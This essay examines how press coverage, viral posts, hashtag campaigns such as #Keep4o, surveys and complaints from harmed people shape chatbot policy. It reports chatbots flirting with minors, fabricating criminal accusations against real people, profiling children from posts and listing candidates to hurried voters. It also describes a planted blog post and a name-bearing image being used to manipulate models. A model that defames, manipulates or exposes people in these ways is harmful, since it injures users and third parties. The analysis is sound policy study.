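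Klonick doesn't think the media played a major role on their own. Companies responded when coverage coincided with collective action by users, as in the long campaign against Facebook's removal of breastfeeding photographs, or when a public figure was involved. In September 2016, Facebook removed a famous photograph posted by the Norwegian author Tom Egeland, which showed a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack. It also removed copies posted by a newspaper editor and Norway's prime minister. The editor published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on his paper's front page, and within hours Facebook admitted a mistake and promised to rewrite the rule.

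Facebook had probably removed the same photograph thousands of times before. Anyone whose copy it deleted could have explained as well as the editor did that the picture was a historical document. The new rule may well have been better, but Facebook treated the same complaint differently once well-known people made it. The example of the nurse and the senator shows the same problem.

### Meta's rules for chats with children

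On 14 August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which chatbot replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false stories about public figures if it labelled the stories untrue. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

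Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and told Reuters that it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children after receiving the reporter's questions earlier that month. Because Meta itself linked the change to those questions, this is the strongest grade of evidence that a report led to a change. The prospect of publication was enough to prompt the change, contrary to Senator Edward Markey's later complaint that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public.

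Reuters also avoided the usual argument about whether a few bad conversations are representative, because its evidence was a leaked document of Meta's rules. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots would have sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. Meta changed the chatbots but called the newspaper's testing "manufactured" (Nusca, 2025, *Meta changes AI chatbots after report*). A company can say that about almost any transcript, but Meta could not say it about its own rules, which were enough to show what it permitted. Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that Meta was using this operational document to train the model. Willison (2025) calls such documents some of the best available documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave, and wishes that AI companies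 would disclose more of them.

The document could not show how often chatbots flirted with children, but Meta didn't need to know that before removing the passages. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were mistakes that contradicted the company's existing policies. If he was right, Reuters was holding Meta to its own rules; otherwise, it had found a rule that Meta would not defend in public. No user had a good claim to keep the passages in either case, so there was very little reason not to remove them.

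Exposure isn't always a good test of a rule. Any detailed guide to what a model may say has to include ugly examples, and some defensible rules look terrible in a headline. A rule that lets a chatbot discuss overdoses with drug users might save lives, yet a company could drop it as soon as a reporter asked about it. When Reuters published its story, Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version of the document. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Meta had kept those passages because it thought they were right or because they had attracted less attention.

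Meta went further on 29 August, when it began training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and to refer them to professional help instead, according to The Decoder (2025). It also limited teenagers to chatbot characters designed for education and creativity. A spokeswoman, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. She called the new measures "interim changes" and said more permanent ones would follow.

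These restrictions are harder to attribute to Reuters alone. Newsio's *Meta changes teen AI chatbot responses as Senate begins probe* (2025) connects them to lawmakers' concerns. The A.V. Club's *Meta chatbots will now avoid bringing up topics like suicide and self-harm* notes that 44 state attorneys general had written to Meta and other AI companies about protecting children. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* adds that The Washington Post had recently reported on Meta's chatbots coaching teenagers' accounts through suicide. Meta had also faced bad press in January, when it deleted AI-generated accounts after journalists and users shared the accounts' replies, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta seems to have been responding to sustained criticism, as in the social media study, more than to one article.

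The restrictions also needed more justification than the removal of the passages did. The Washington Post's findings were good grounds for a quick measure on suicide, where a delay could lead to a death. But a chatbot that won't talk about an eating disorder also turns away a teenager who has told nobody else and may not call the helpline it suggests. Whether the benefit outweighs that loss is a question for clinicians, parents and teenagers, and Meta could not have heard properly from all of them in two weeks. Meta was therefore right to call the changes interim, provided that it did reconsider them.

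Meta already had some of the information it needed to act. The Journal's April investigation found that staff in several departments had raised concerns about the chatbots, and Markey had written to Zuckerberg about them as early as September 2023. Pressure is useful in a case like this, where people inside and outside the company had given it reasons to act and it had not done enough.

### A mother's video

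People no longer need a newspaper to start this process. In September 2026, Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and one of her daughters singing in a car. Dupré (2026) reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that Meta AI then suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" underneath the video. When Robins clicked on it, the chatbot named both of her daughters. It then suggested questions about where Robins lived and how old her daughters were, and answered the ones about their ages using relatives' birthday posts and a birth announcement.

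Robins had only a few hundred followers when she described this on Instagram, according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026). Her video went viral, and within days Meta told The Verge that the feature had "missed the mark" and that the company had fixed the problem. The screenshots were enough to establish what had happened, and Meta could check them against its own system. Removing intrusive suggestions about children also takes almost nothing away from other users, so even one confirmed case justified the change.

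Robins said that the chatbot had shown her a photograph she had deleted years earlier. TRT Haber's *Annenin paylaşımı Meta'yı değişikliğe zorladı* reported Meta's reply that she had deleted it only shortly before making her video and that a temporary error had kept it visible. More importantly, Meta apologised for the questions but defended the answers. Infobae's *Meta revisará las sugerencias de su IA* (2026) reported its claim that the chatbot drew only on posts that the person asking could already see. That defence misses part of the complaint, because the chatbot took seconds to assemble the birthday posts into a profile of two children, which a stranger who could find each post separately might never have bothered to do.

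A viral post is more effective at getting a company to fix the problem in the screenshot than at getting it to reconsider the underlying design, because the pressure falls once the embarrassing feature is gone. In getting the fix, Robins also lost some of the privacy she was trying to protect. She told Marketplace that it was uncomfortable to find herself in the middle of a public debate about AI and privacy.

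### Testing chatbots before an election

Journalists can also report on systematic tests or run their own, as The New York Times did with Grok. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). In October, 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline, vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. When asked about an election in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

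Microsoft replied that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still testing them. It did not say what it had changed or whether IFPG's findings had prompted the changes. Anthropic disputed the method because IFPG had sent some of its questions through the programming interface that developers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not be active. IFPG answered that it had compared the interface with the ordinary website in a separate internal study and found similar results.

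A similar argument took place before the 2024 election. In a test by election officials and AI researchers, more than half of five models' answers were inaccurate, including Llama 2's answer that Californians could vote by text message. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that Meta's consumer chatbot mostly referred the same questions to official sources. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* accepts that such tests don't exactly reproduce what people see on their phones, but treats them as one way to estimate it.

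The companies have a point, since a product's filters and system prompt affect its answers. Testers can address the objection by also running a random sample of their questions on the website and publishing both sets of answers. IFPG seems to have run such a sample, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it could be until others can examine it.

The figures also depend heavily on how testers count. IFPG found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers to all its questions. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates models, found at least one error in nearly 40% of eight chatbots' answers about the same elections, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. The two groups used different questions, chatbots and standards, so the figures could both be right. But a company that responds to headlines will treat the second as a problem eight times as large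 as the first. When Forum AI published an earlier test in May, Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reported. The request was reasonable, because engineers can learn very little about what to fix from a percentage alone.

The dispute matters more for deciding which company did worst than for deciding what to do first. A company could put a link to the official election website above every answer about how to vote. The link would barely inconvenience users, so it would be worthwhile even if the true error rate were a small fraction of IFPG's figure. The timing was a bigger problem, because NPR published its story on 2 November, the day before the election, when a corrected registration deadline could no longer help most people who had missed it.

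NPR's reporters also ran their own test, posing as voters with various political views and asking five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates who matched their stated views. An expert at the Brennan Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, told NPR that chatbots shouldn't recommend candidates at all. A busy voter who wants to know which candidates support abortion rights might disagree. Unlike correcting a wrong deadline, deciding whether chatbots should provide such lists is a matter for the lasting rule, and the transcripts can't settle it.

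Journalism can change a chatbot's answers without any decision by the company, because many chatbots search the web. UA.News describes a test in which three AI tools repeated a false accusation against a Texas candidate. After fact-checkers had widely debunked it, the same tools cited them. The effect can also be harmful. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* recounts how a BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes writing a fake blog post that named him the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Within a day, several chatbots were repeating parts of it. A tester checking whether a company has fixed a problem therefore has to use new examples, because the coverage itself may have corrected the chatbot's answers to the old ones.

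### Whose problems become news

Journalists can reasonably claim to act for the public because they publish their reasons for others to check and normally print the company's reply. Readers of NPR's story could weigh Anthropic's objection against IFPG's answer, which nobody could do with Amazon's phone calls about Fable 5. Open argument improves how a company makes decisions, even if no user has voted for the journalist.

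Editors choose stories for their news value, which is only loosely related to how much harm a problem does. Stories about children, sex, celebrities or elections attract more readers than a story about a model giving a slightly wrong drug dose. Journalists also gain more from revealing a scandal than from showing that a model is too restrictive. As a result, coverage tends to push companies to make their models refuse more.

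The language and country of a report also affect its influence. The study of social networks used only English-language outlets because its researchers expected American companies to pay attention to them, and they left open whether companies care as much about bad press in their smaller markets. Problems worth reporting occur in those markets too. Digital Trends describes a test during Hungary's 2026 election in which ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90% of trials that used a detailed profile of a Tisza supporter. In Scotland, testers found factual errors in 34.1% of answers from five AI services. Robins's complaint reached Spanish and Turkish readers within days, but a Turkish mother's complaint about the same feature might well have had trouble reaching English-speaking readers.

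These biases are a reason to treat a news story like any other report, and not to let a newspaper's view of good behaviour become the default for people in a hundred countries.

### The only route for many people

Defenders of the press can reply that people without contacts often have no other way to be heard. Meta's record with fraud on its social networks lends this argument considerable support, although it concerns scams and not AI models. In 2023, its safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these, according to internal documents described in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Its staff hoped to reduce the figure to 75%.

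Horwitz interviewed a Canadian air force recruiter whose Facebook account had been taken over and used to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She estimates that she and her friends reported it more than 100 times. Before Meta took the account offline, a former colleague lost about US$28,000 and at least four other people also lost money. By contrast, Meta removed two advertisers when Reuters asked about them. Meta's own staff had listed both among the worst scammers more than six months earlier.

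This makes it hard to tell people that they should have used the proper form. Somebody who has sent a form and heard nothing does nothing wrong by going to a newspaper, and the newspaper helps the company's other users by taking the complaint seriously. The outcome is unfair because the company fails to read the other complaints it receives.

Still, the press can't replace a working channel. If Meta was mishandling 96,000 valid reports a week, even a newspaper that did nothing else could investigate only a tiny fraction of them, and it would pick the most striking. A journalist can help more people by exposing the channel's failure, as Horwitz did, than by getting one more report resolved. When a story reveals a flaw in a model, the company can also help people who weren't in the story by searching its old reports for the same flaw, fixing the versions that never reached a newspaper, and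 finding out why nobody acted on the first report.

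## Vocal users and the people who do not complain

A company that searches its old reports will still hear only from people who sent one. Most users never complain about a model, and some people it affects don't use it. How far complaints should guide a change therefore depends partly on how representative the complainants are, meaning how closely they resemble, or speak for, everyone the change affects.

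A group can speak for people it doesn't resemble. The officers of a patients' association may be healthy lawyers and still speak for its members, because the members elected them and can replace them. Usually nobody has elected the people who post under a hashtag, so they can claim to represent other users only on the grounds that they resemble them.

A sound report of a dangerous dose doesn't need to be representative. Representativeness matters when a group claims that users in general want something, or when whether a rule is good depends on what users want.

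### Numbers, intensity and effect

Suppose a company plans to make its chatbot's replies much shorter. It could ask how many people favour or oppose the change, how strongly they feel, and how much better or worse off each would be. The answers can support different decisions. An office worker may be furious about the shorter replies but get used to them within a week. A man recovering from a stroke, who relied on slow, full explanations, may lose a great deal and stop using the product without complaining.

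A small group can deserve extra weight because a change harms it most. Suppose that each day, 1,000 people like this man each lose the equivalent of an hour, while a million other users each save one second. The small group loses 1,000 hours a day and everyone else gains about 278, so the change does more harm than good even though 99.9% of the people affected benefit. With ten million other users, the gain would be about 2,780 hours, and someone who simply adds up benefits and harms would support the change. Others would still object that no number of saved seconds makes up for one person's lost independence, but both sides agree that the number of people who benefit doesn't settle the question.

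The company can give the man's report extra weight without giving him a veto. If it adds a setting that restores long replies, he keeps what he needs and everyone else gets the shorter ones.

How a change affects a person is also easier to check than how strongly they feel about it. Anyone can claim to be devastated, but a company can ask what the person used to do with the model, what they can no longer do, and whether another model or setting would help.

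### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. In April, it had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o flattering. Thousands of people protested the removal within hours, many of them under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

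On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it until 3 April in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks). An organisation therefore had about nine weeks to adjust, while someone who used the model alone at home had 15 days.

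OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say whether this was a share of all ChatGPT users or only of paying customers, the only users for whom it had restored the model. If it meant all users, and 5% of them paid, for example, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so. Even 0.1% of 100 million daily users is 100,000 people. Still, the figure is better evidence of how many people wanted the model than any count of protests, because it includes users who never posted anything.

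OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August is defensible. OpenAI had to pay to run another model, but people who were happy with GPT-5 could keep using it. The protesters therefore didn't need to show that most users agreed with them, only that they had lost something OpenAI could give back without taking much from anyone else. The restoration also made sense as a temporary measure, because many of them had no time to adapt their work.

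Vocal users' influence on later models needs more justification. OpenAI says that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. By January most people were using GPT-5.2, whether or not they had missed GPT-4o. OpenAI may have had evidence that other users also wanted a warmer model, but it cites none in its announcement. It also added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, which are a better answer to a minority's complaint because each user can choose for themselves.

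The retirement raises the opposite problem, because the 0.1% figure shows that few people would lose the model but not how much each of them would lose. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one user who called GPT-4o "a vital accessibility aid" and another who described it as vital support for people with disabilities and chronic illness. If OpenAI had found such claims true, it would have had a strong reason to give those users more time or help them move to another model, though it would not have had to run GPT-4o forever. Whether or not the claims were true, fifteen days' notice is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise.

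### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the first nine days of the protest, using 1,482 English posts on X from 381 accounts. Two researchers coded every post by hand. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Nearly 60% fitted none of the study's ten categories. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and 208 accounts posted only once.

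Lai also examined why private disappointment turned into a demand for rights. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, but there were only 31 of these. This suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, and that more notice might have reduced it even if the outcome had been the same. But people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to describe a change as forced. Lai cautions that people on social media perform for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage.

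A later study covers much more of the campaign. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages that 6,270 accounts published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini to code the posts. Of the 57,419 clear enough to code, 48% made a specific demand. Among those, 46% asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o. Only 19% asked for access and nothing else. A company that treated every post as a vote for keeping the old model would have misread many of them.

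These percentages are provisional. Wu has so far checked only the coding of users' reasons, not the coding of their demands. The check compared how five language models and one person coded 200 posts. They agreed reasonably well on the main categories and less well on exact combinations.

Wu's sample is about 42 times as large as Lai's, but that does not make it more representative. Both samples consist of people who cared enough to post under a campaign's hashtag, which someone who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to do. Both researchers say their samples may not reflect other users' views. The studies are good evidence of what campaigners asked for and why, but they cannot show how many users agreed.

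Wu argues that users know things about a model's replacement that a company's benchmarks miss, and that they should have a formal way to report what they know before a major change. This is a good argument for hearing from users, whether or not they are typical. For example, a novelist can show that a new model ruins a particular way of working without speaking for any other novelist.

### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

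Many protesters claimed that newer models had less empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by comparing GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each ten turns long. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each model and used software to score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

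| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger and worse at holding back advice that a professional should give, and both differences were statistically significant. In one conversation where a 17-year-old reveals a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

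This is weak evidence that the protesters were wrong. A language model did the scoring, and nobody has compared its scores with those of human experts. Michael Keeman founded the company that owns the scoring software. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the full GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default. The scripted users could not react to a reply that felt cold. A clinical measure of empathy may also miss the humour or playfulness that people enjoyed, and someone can prefer GPT-4o even if the newer models are equally empathetic.

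The results on crises matter more for representativeness. Keeman and Keeman point out that users remember a model's best moments, while a person in crisis cannot judge whether the model recognised it. If GPT-4o did miss more crises, the people it served worst were probably among the least likely to join a campaign about it. OpenAI would have needed to look for missed crises in tests and clinical reports.

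### How posts can mislead

Posts about a change can differ greatly from users' opinions of it. Suppose a model has 100 million users. One million of them strongly oppose a change, and 1% of these, or 10,000 people, post about it. Another 60 million mildly favour the change, but only 0.001% of them, or 600 people, post. The rest have no opinion.

| Users' view | Number of users | Share who post | Posts |
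|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| Mildly in favour | 60 million | 0.001% | 600 |
| No opinion | 39 million | 0% | 0 |

Of the 10,600 posts, 94% oppose the change, although supporters outnumber opponents by 60 to 1. If each person posts at most once, the general relation is

opposing posts / supporting posts = (opponents / supporters) × (opponents' posting rate / supporters' posting rate).

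Here that is 1/60 × 1,000, or about 16.7. A company that knew how much more likely opponents were to post could divide 16.7 by that number to recover the true balance. Companies normally don't know that number, and they can't learn it by reading more posts.

None of this shows that the company should go ahead. If each opponent would lose more than 60 times as much as each supporter would gain, the change would do more harm than good. The difference in posting rates is some evidence that opponents care more, since people seldom post about things that hardly matter to them. But it doesn't measure how much more they care, because posting also depends on free time, followers, confidence in the language and whether a campaign has asked people to post.

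Online discussion of chatbots is more negative than positive even when no protest is under way. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 and used a language model to judge the attitude of those that mentioned a single model. Of those posts, 38% were negative and 20% positive. If a company finds twice as many complaints as compliments after a release, that may therefore be the usual ratio.

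Rahimzadeh and colleagues deal with this by comparing posts before and after each release. They found a backlash after GPT-5 and a recovery with GPT-5.1. That comparison is much more useful than a raw count, although it can't separate a change in people's opinions from a change in who posts. The share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative also rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, so a company has to compare each release with the weeks just before it.

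### Complaints about aircraft noise

Repeated complaints from the same people distort the picture further. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls where aircraft fly, received 26,390 complaints and inquiries from 6,947 people in 2025, according to its *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns, 2025*. Of those people, 168 repeat complainants sent 62% of the total. One person in Denton, Texas, sent 3,387, or more than nine a day. Complaints were also concentrated in 2024, when the FAA says 21 people in five postal districts sent 37% of them.

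The protest over GPT-4o was less concentrated than the complaints to the FAA. The ten busiest accounts in Lai's sample were 2.6% of all accounts and wrote 28% of the posts. The FAA's repeat complainants were 2.4% of the people who wrote in, and their share of the complaints was more than double that 28%.

Counting people instead of messages can reverse a ranking. Dallas Fort Worth airport drew more noise complaints than any other in 2025, but all 3,394 came from eight people. New York's Kennedy airport drew 2,307 from 123 people, so an official who wanted to know where noise bothered the most people would start with Kennedy.

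Every complaint from the person in Denton could be accurate, since someone who lives under a flight path may well hear more than nine loud aircraft a day. An official would have to measure the noise at the house to find out. Similarly, the busiest account in Lai's study posted 79 times, and its owner may have lost more than anyone else when GPT-4o disappeared. A company should count that person once and then find out how badly the change affected them.

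The FAA left 17,403 repeat or non-qualifying complaints unanswered in 2025. It is reasonable not to keep answering the same complaint, provided that someone considered it properly the first time. But Martha's Vineyard Airport's *Will filing a noise complaint change how the airport operates?* (2025) tells residents that the FAA does not consider noise complaints when it decides on flight paths, even though staff spend considerable time every quarter handling and analysing them. A right to be heard means very little if complaints cannot affect any decision. An AI company's users at least need to know that a well-founded complaint can lead to an investigation.

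### Asking a sample of the public

A company can avoid much of this distortion by choosing whom to ask. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people across 19 countries, with roughly a third of the participants in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own languages. Each saw 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each prompt, and explained the ranking.

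OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' views, because the reasoning model had also learned from data about human preferences and so might have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

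A researcher and an automated system each turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the survey led OpenAI to update its guidelines on political content.

The survey is much better evidence than a hashtag of what a broad public wants, because anger did not determine who took part. But OpenAI selected the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decisions, so participants could influence the outcome but not decide it. OpenAI did not ask them afterward whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. It also acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy.

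OpenAI had reasons for keeping the final decision. Participants ranked replies without weighing one principle against another, and someone who wants a chatbot to write erotica may not have considered how the company would keep children away from it. OpenAI says that more consequential changes need further deliberation and expert advice. That is sensible, but it also lets the company call for more deliberation only when the public's view is inconvenient. Publishing the rejected proposals with the reasons for rejecting them, as OpenAI did for some of them, makes that harder to do unnoticed.

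A later round of the project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at people's reasons. It released about 15,000 criteria for a good reply that participants had written or rated, covering 986 prompts. The researchers then tested the criteria on new replies with 982 people, 685 from the original survey and 297 newcomers from 31 countries. The criteria predicted the group's preferences better than an individual's. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time, while individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply slightly more than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

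The researchers produced a full set of criteria, including ones that conflict, and a core set of at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, and someone had asked for the Islamic context that helps explain the practice. That request is in the full set but not the core set. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant views among participants.

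Their method also gave unusual suggestions little chance to win support, because nobody else saw or rated the criteria that participants wrote themselves. In the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, by contrast, participants judged one another's values. Someone with rare experience needs others to consider it in this way, because it will be lost as noise in a survey that only averages first opinions.

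### Whom a survey leaves out

Even a random survey of 1,000 users would miss most rare harms, for the same reason that ordinary testing does. If 0.1% of users choose GPT-4o, the survey has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.999^1,000). If a model harms one user in 100,000, the survey has a 99% chance of including nobody who was harmed.

A larger sample would help only if the company asked the right question. OpenAI chose the prompts, so its participants could not reveal a failure that it had not thought to include. They also judged replies without experiencing the consequences.

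Complaints and surveys therefore work best together, because a company can use complaints to decide what to ask and a survey to estimate how many people agree. For a change that affects a small group, the company should also sample that group separately. Before it retired GPT-4o, OpenAI could have surveyed 500 people who still used the model and 500 who didn't. It would have had to weight each group by its real size to estimate what users wanted overall, so that the 0.1% who still used the model did not count as half of everyone. It could have used the first group's answers alone to learn how hard the retirement would be on the people who depended on the model.

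That works when a company can identify the affected group from its own records, but those records won't identify people who have never used the product, such as a man whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime in a conversation with his employer. A survey of users would also miss him, and the company may not learn about him unless he complains.

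## Complaints from people the model has harmed

If a chatbot falsely accuses a man of a crime, he deserves an answer whether or not he resembles other users or speaks for them. He has standing, a special claim to be heard because the model's behaviour harmed him. In law, standing is the right to bring a case, but a person can have a moral claim on a company even if no court would hear it.

### What harm entitles a person to

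A man whom the model has falsely accused of a crime could ask the company to correct what the model says about him, to stop the model from falsely accusing other people, or to give him a say in how it discusses crime in general. His standing as the person harmed supports these requests to very different degrees.

A mayor whom a model falsely accuses of taking bribes has a strong claim to a correction. A company can reasonably ask a tester to show that a failure is systematic before it changes a model for everyone, but it can't reasonably ask the mayor for this, because it would owe him the correction even if the model had never invented a crime for anybody else. A well-made correction also changes only the answers about him, so it barely affects other users, and the company should make it on fairly modest evidence. It still needs some evidence, since a mayor who really had taken bribes might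 send the same complaint. The company must check the accusation because the complaint comes from the person accused, but it should use court records and news archives to determine whether the accusation is false.

His case is evidence for a general fix. Like any single case, it doesn't show how often the model fails, but it proves that the failure has hurt someone, which a red-teamer's transcript usually can't. The better argument for a general fix is that everyone the model falsely accuses has the same claim to a correction, including people who will never find out about the accusation.

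Standing is a much weaker reason to give someone a say over policy. Suppose he wants the chatbot to refuse every question about whether a living person has a criminal record. That refusal could harm a mother who is about to hire a childminder, and then she would have standing too. The company can learn from their experiences what harm each rule can do, but not which rule is better.

Someone might object that companies write bad policies because nobody writing them has suffered from them. That is a good reason to consult harmed people before setting a lasting rule, and to believe them about what the harm was like, but it doesn't justify giving the first person to complain more influence than the other people the rule affects.

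### The names that ended conversations

In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, discovered that ChatGPT was generating false claims that he had gone to prison for bribery. He was actually the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI agreed that April to filter out the false statements. By the middle of the year, any mention of Hood's name ended the conversation with an error message.

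The cause was a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output whenever certain names appeared. Few people noticed until November 2024, when users found that "David Mayer" also triggered it. They soon found other names: the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza, and a David Faber whom nobody could identify. The filter didn't apply to OpenAI's services for developers.

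These tests by outsiders are good evidence that the filter existed and targeted particular names. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions, so the link to Hood's complaint is an inference, but a fairly safe one. A reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed the problem with Hood's name about a month after he threatened to sue.

The other names are harder to explain, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* disputes Ars Technica's claim to know the reasons. Scorza had described how to use European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Turley had written about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented about him, but he had not sued and said OpenAI had never contacted him. Zittrain had made no such complaint. Suing OpenAI did not guarantee a place on the list, since ChatGPT would still discuss Mark Walters, an American radio host who had sued the company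 for defamation.

The filter was a poor correction. It stopped ChatGPT from calling Hood a criminal, but also from saying that he had exposed the bribery. Developers could still get unfiltered answers about him from OpenAI's models.

The filter was also unfair to people who had never complained. Ars Technica points out that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and that a teacher with one of them in class couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. The filter could be abused, too. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image with that name in barely legible type could end a user's session, and a website's owner might have kept ChatGPT off a page by adding a forbidden name to it. The AI Incident Database's entry on the episode, *Incident 855*, lists Hood himself among the people the filter allegedly harmed.

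Techdirt calls such blocks the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, and argues that liability should fall on people who publish a chatbot's claims without checking them. That may be the right rule for damages, but it doesn't address Hood's request, because he couldn't know who would ask the chatbot about him next, and only OpenAI could change the answer that person got.

Blocking the whole name would have been defensible for a week or two while OpenAI built a narrower filter, such as one that stopped only replies connecting this Brian Hood with a prison sentence. But the block lasted at least a year and a half. OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer in early December 2024, saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names still caused the error. Those tests are two years old, and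 it is unclear whether any of the blocks remain.

### A senator's letter about Gemma

Senator Blackburn's complaint to Google combined all three kinds of request. At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, she raised a false story generated by Google's Gemma model, which stated that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that she had publicly defended him. A Google vice-president replied that "hallucinations" were a known issue and that the company was working hard to reduce them. Starbuck had sued Google the week before, and Fox News' *Conservative activist sues Google for defamation* reports that his suit prompted Blackburn to ask Gemma whether anyone had accused her of rape.

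Google's Gemma model generated an answer in which, during a 1987 campaign, a state trooper accused Blackburn of pressing him for prescription drugs and of non-consensual acts, with links to news articles that did not exist. In her letter of 30 October, Blackburn (2025) wrote that neither the accusation nor the trooper existed, and that the campaign was in 1998. She asked Google to explain the answer, remove the material about her and prevent similar fabrications. She also demanded that Google report what it had done about political bias and shut the model down until it could control it.

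Fox News published the letter the next day, in Miller (2025), *Senate Republican demands Google shut down AI model over false rape allegation*. WTMA reported that Google announced Gemma's withdrawal from AI Studio that night, about a day after the date on the letter. Google said it withdrew the model because non-developers had been asking it factual questions. AI Studio required users to attest that they were developers, so Google's explanation implied that some people had ignored this requirement.

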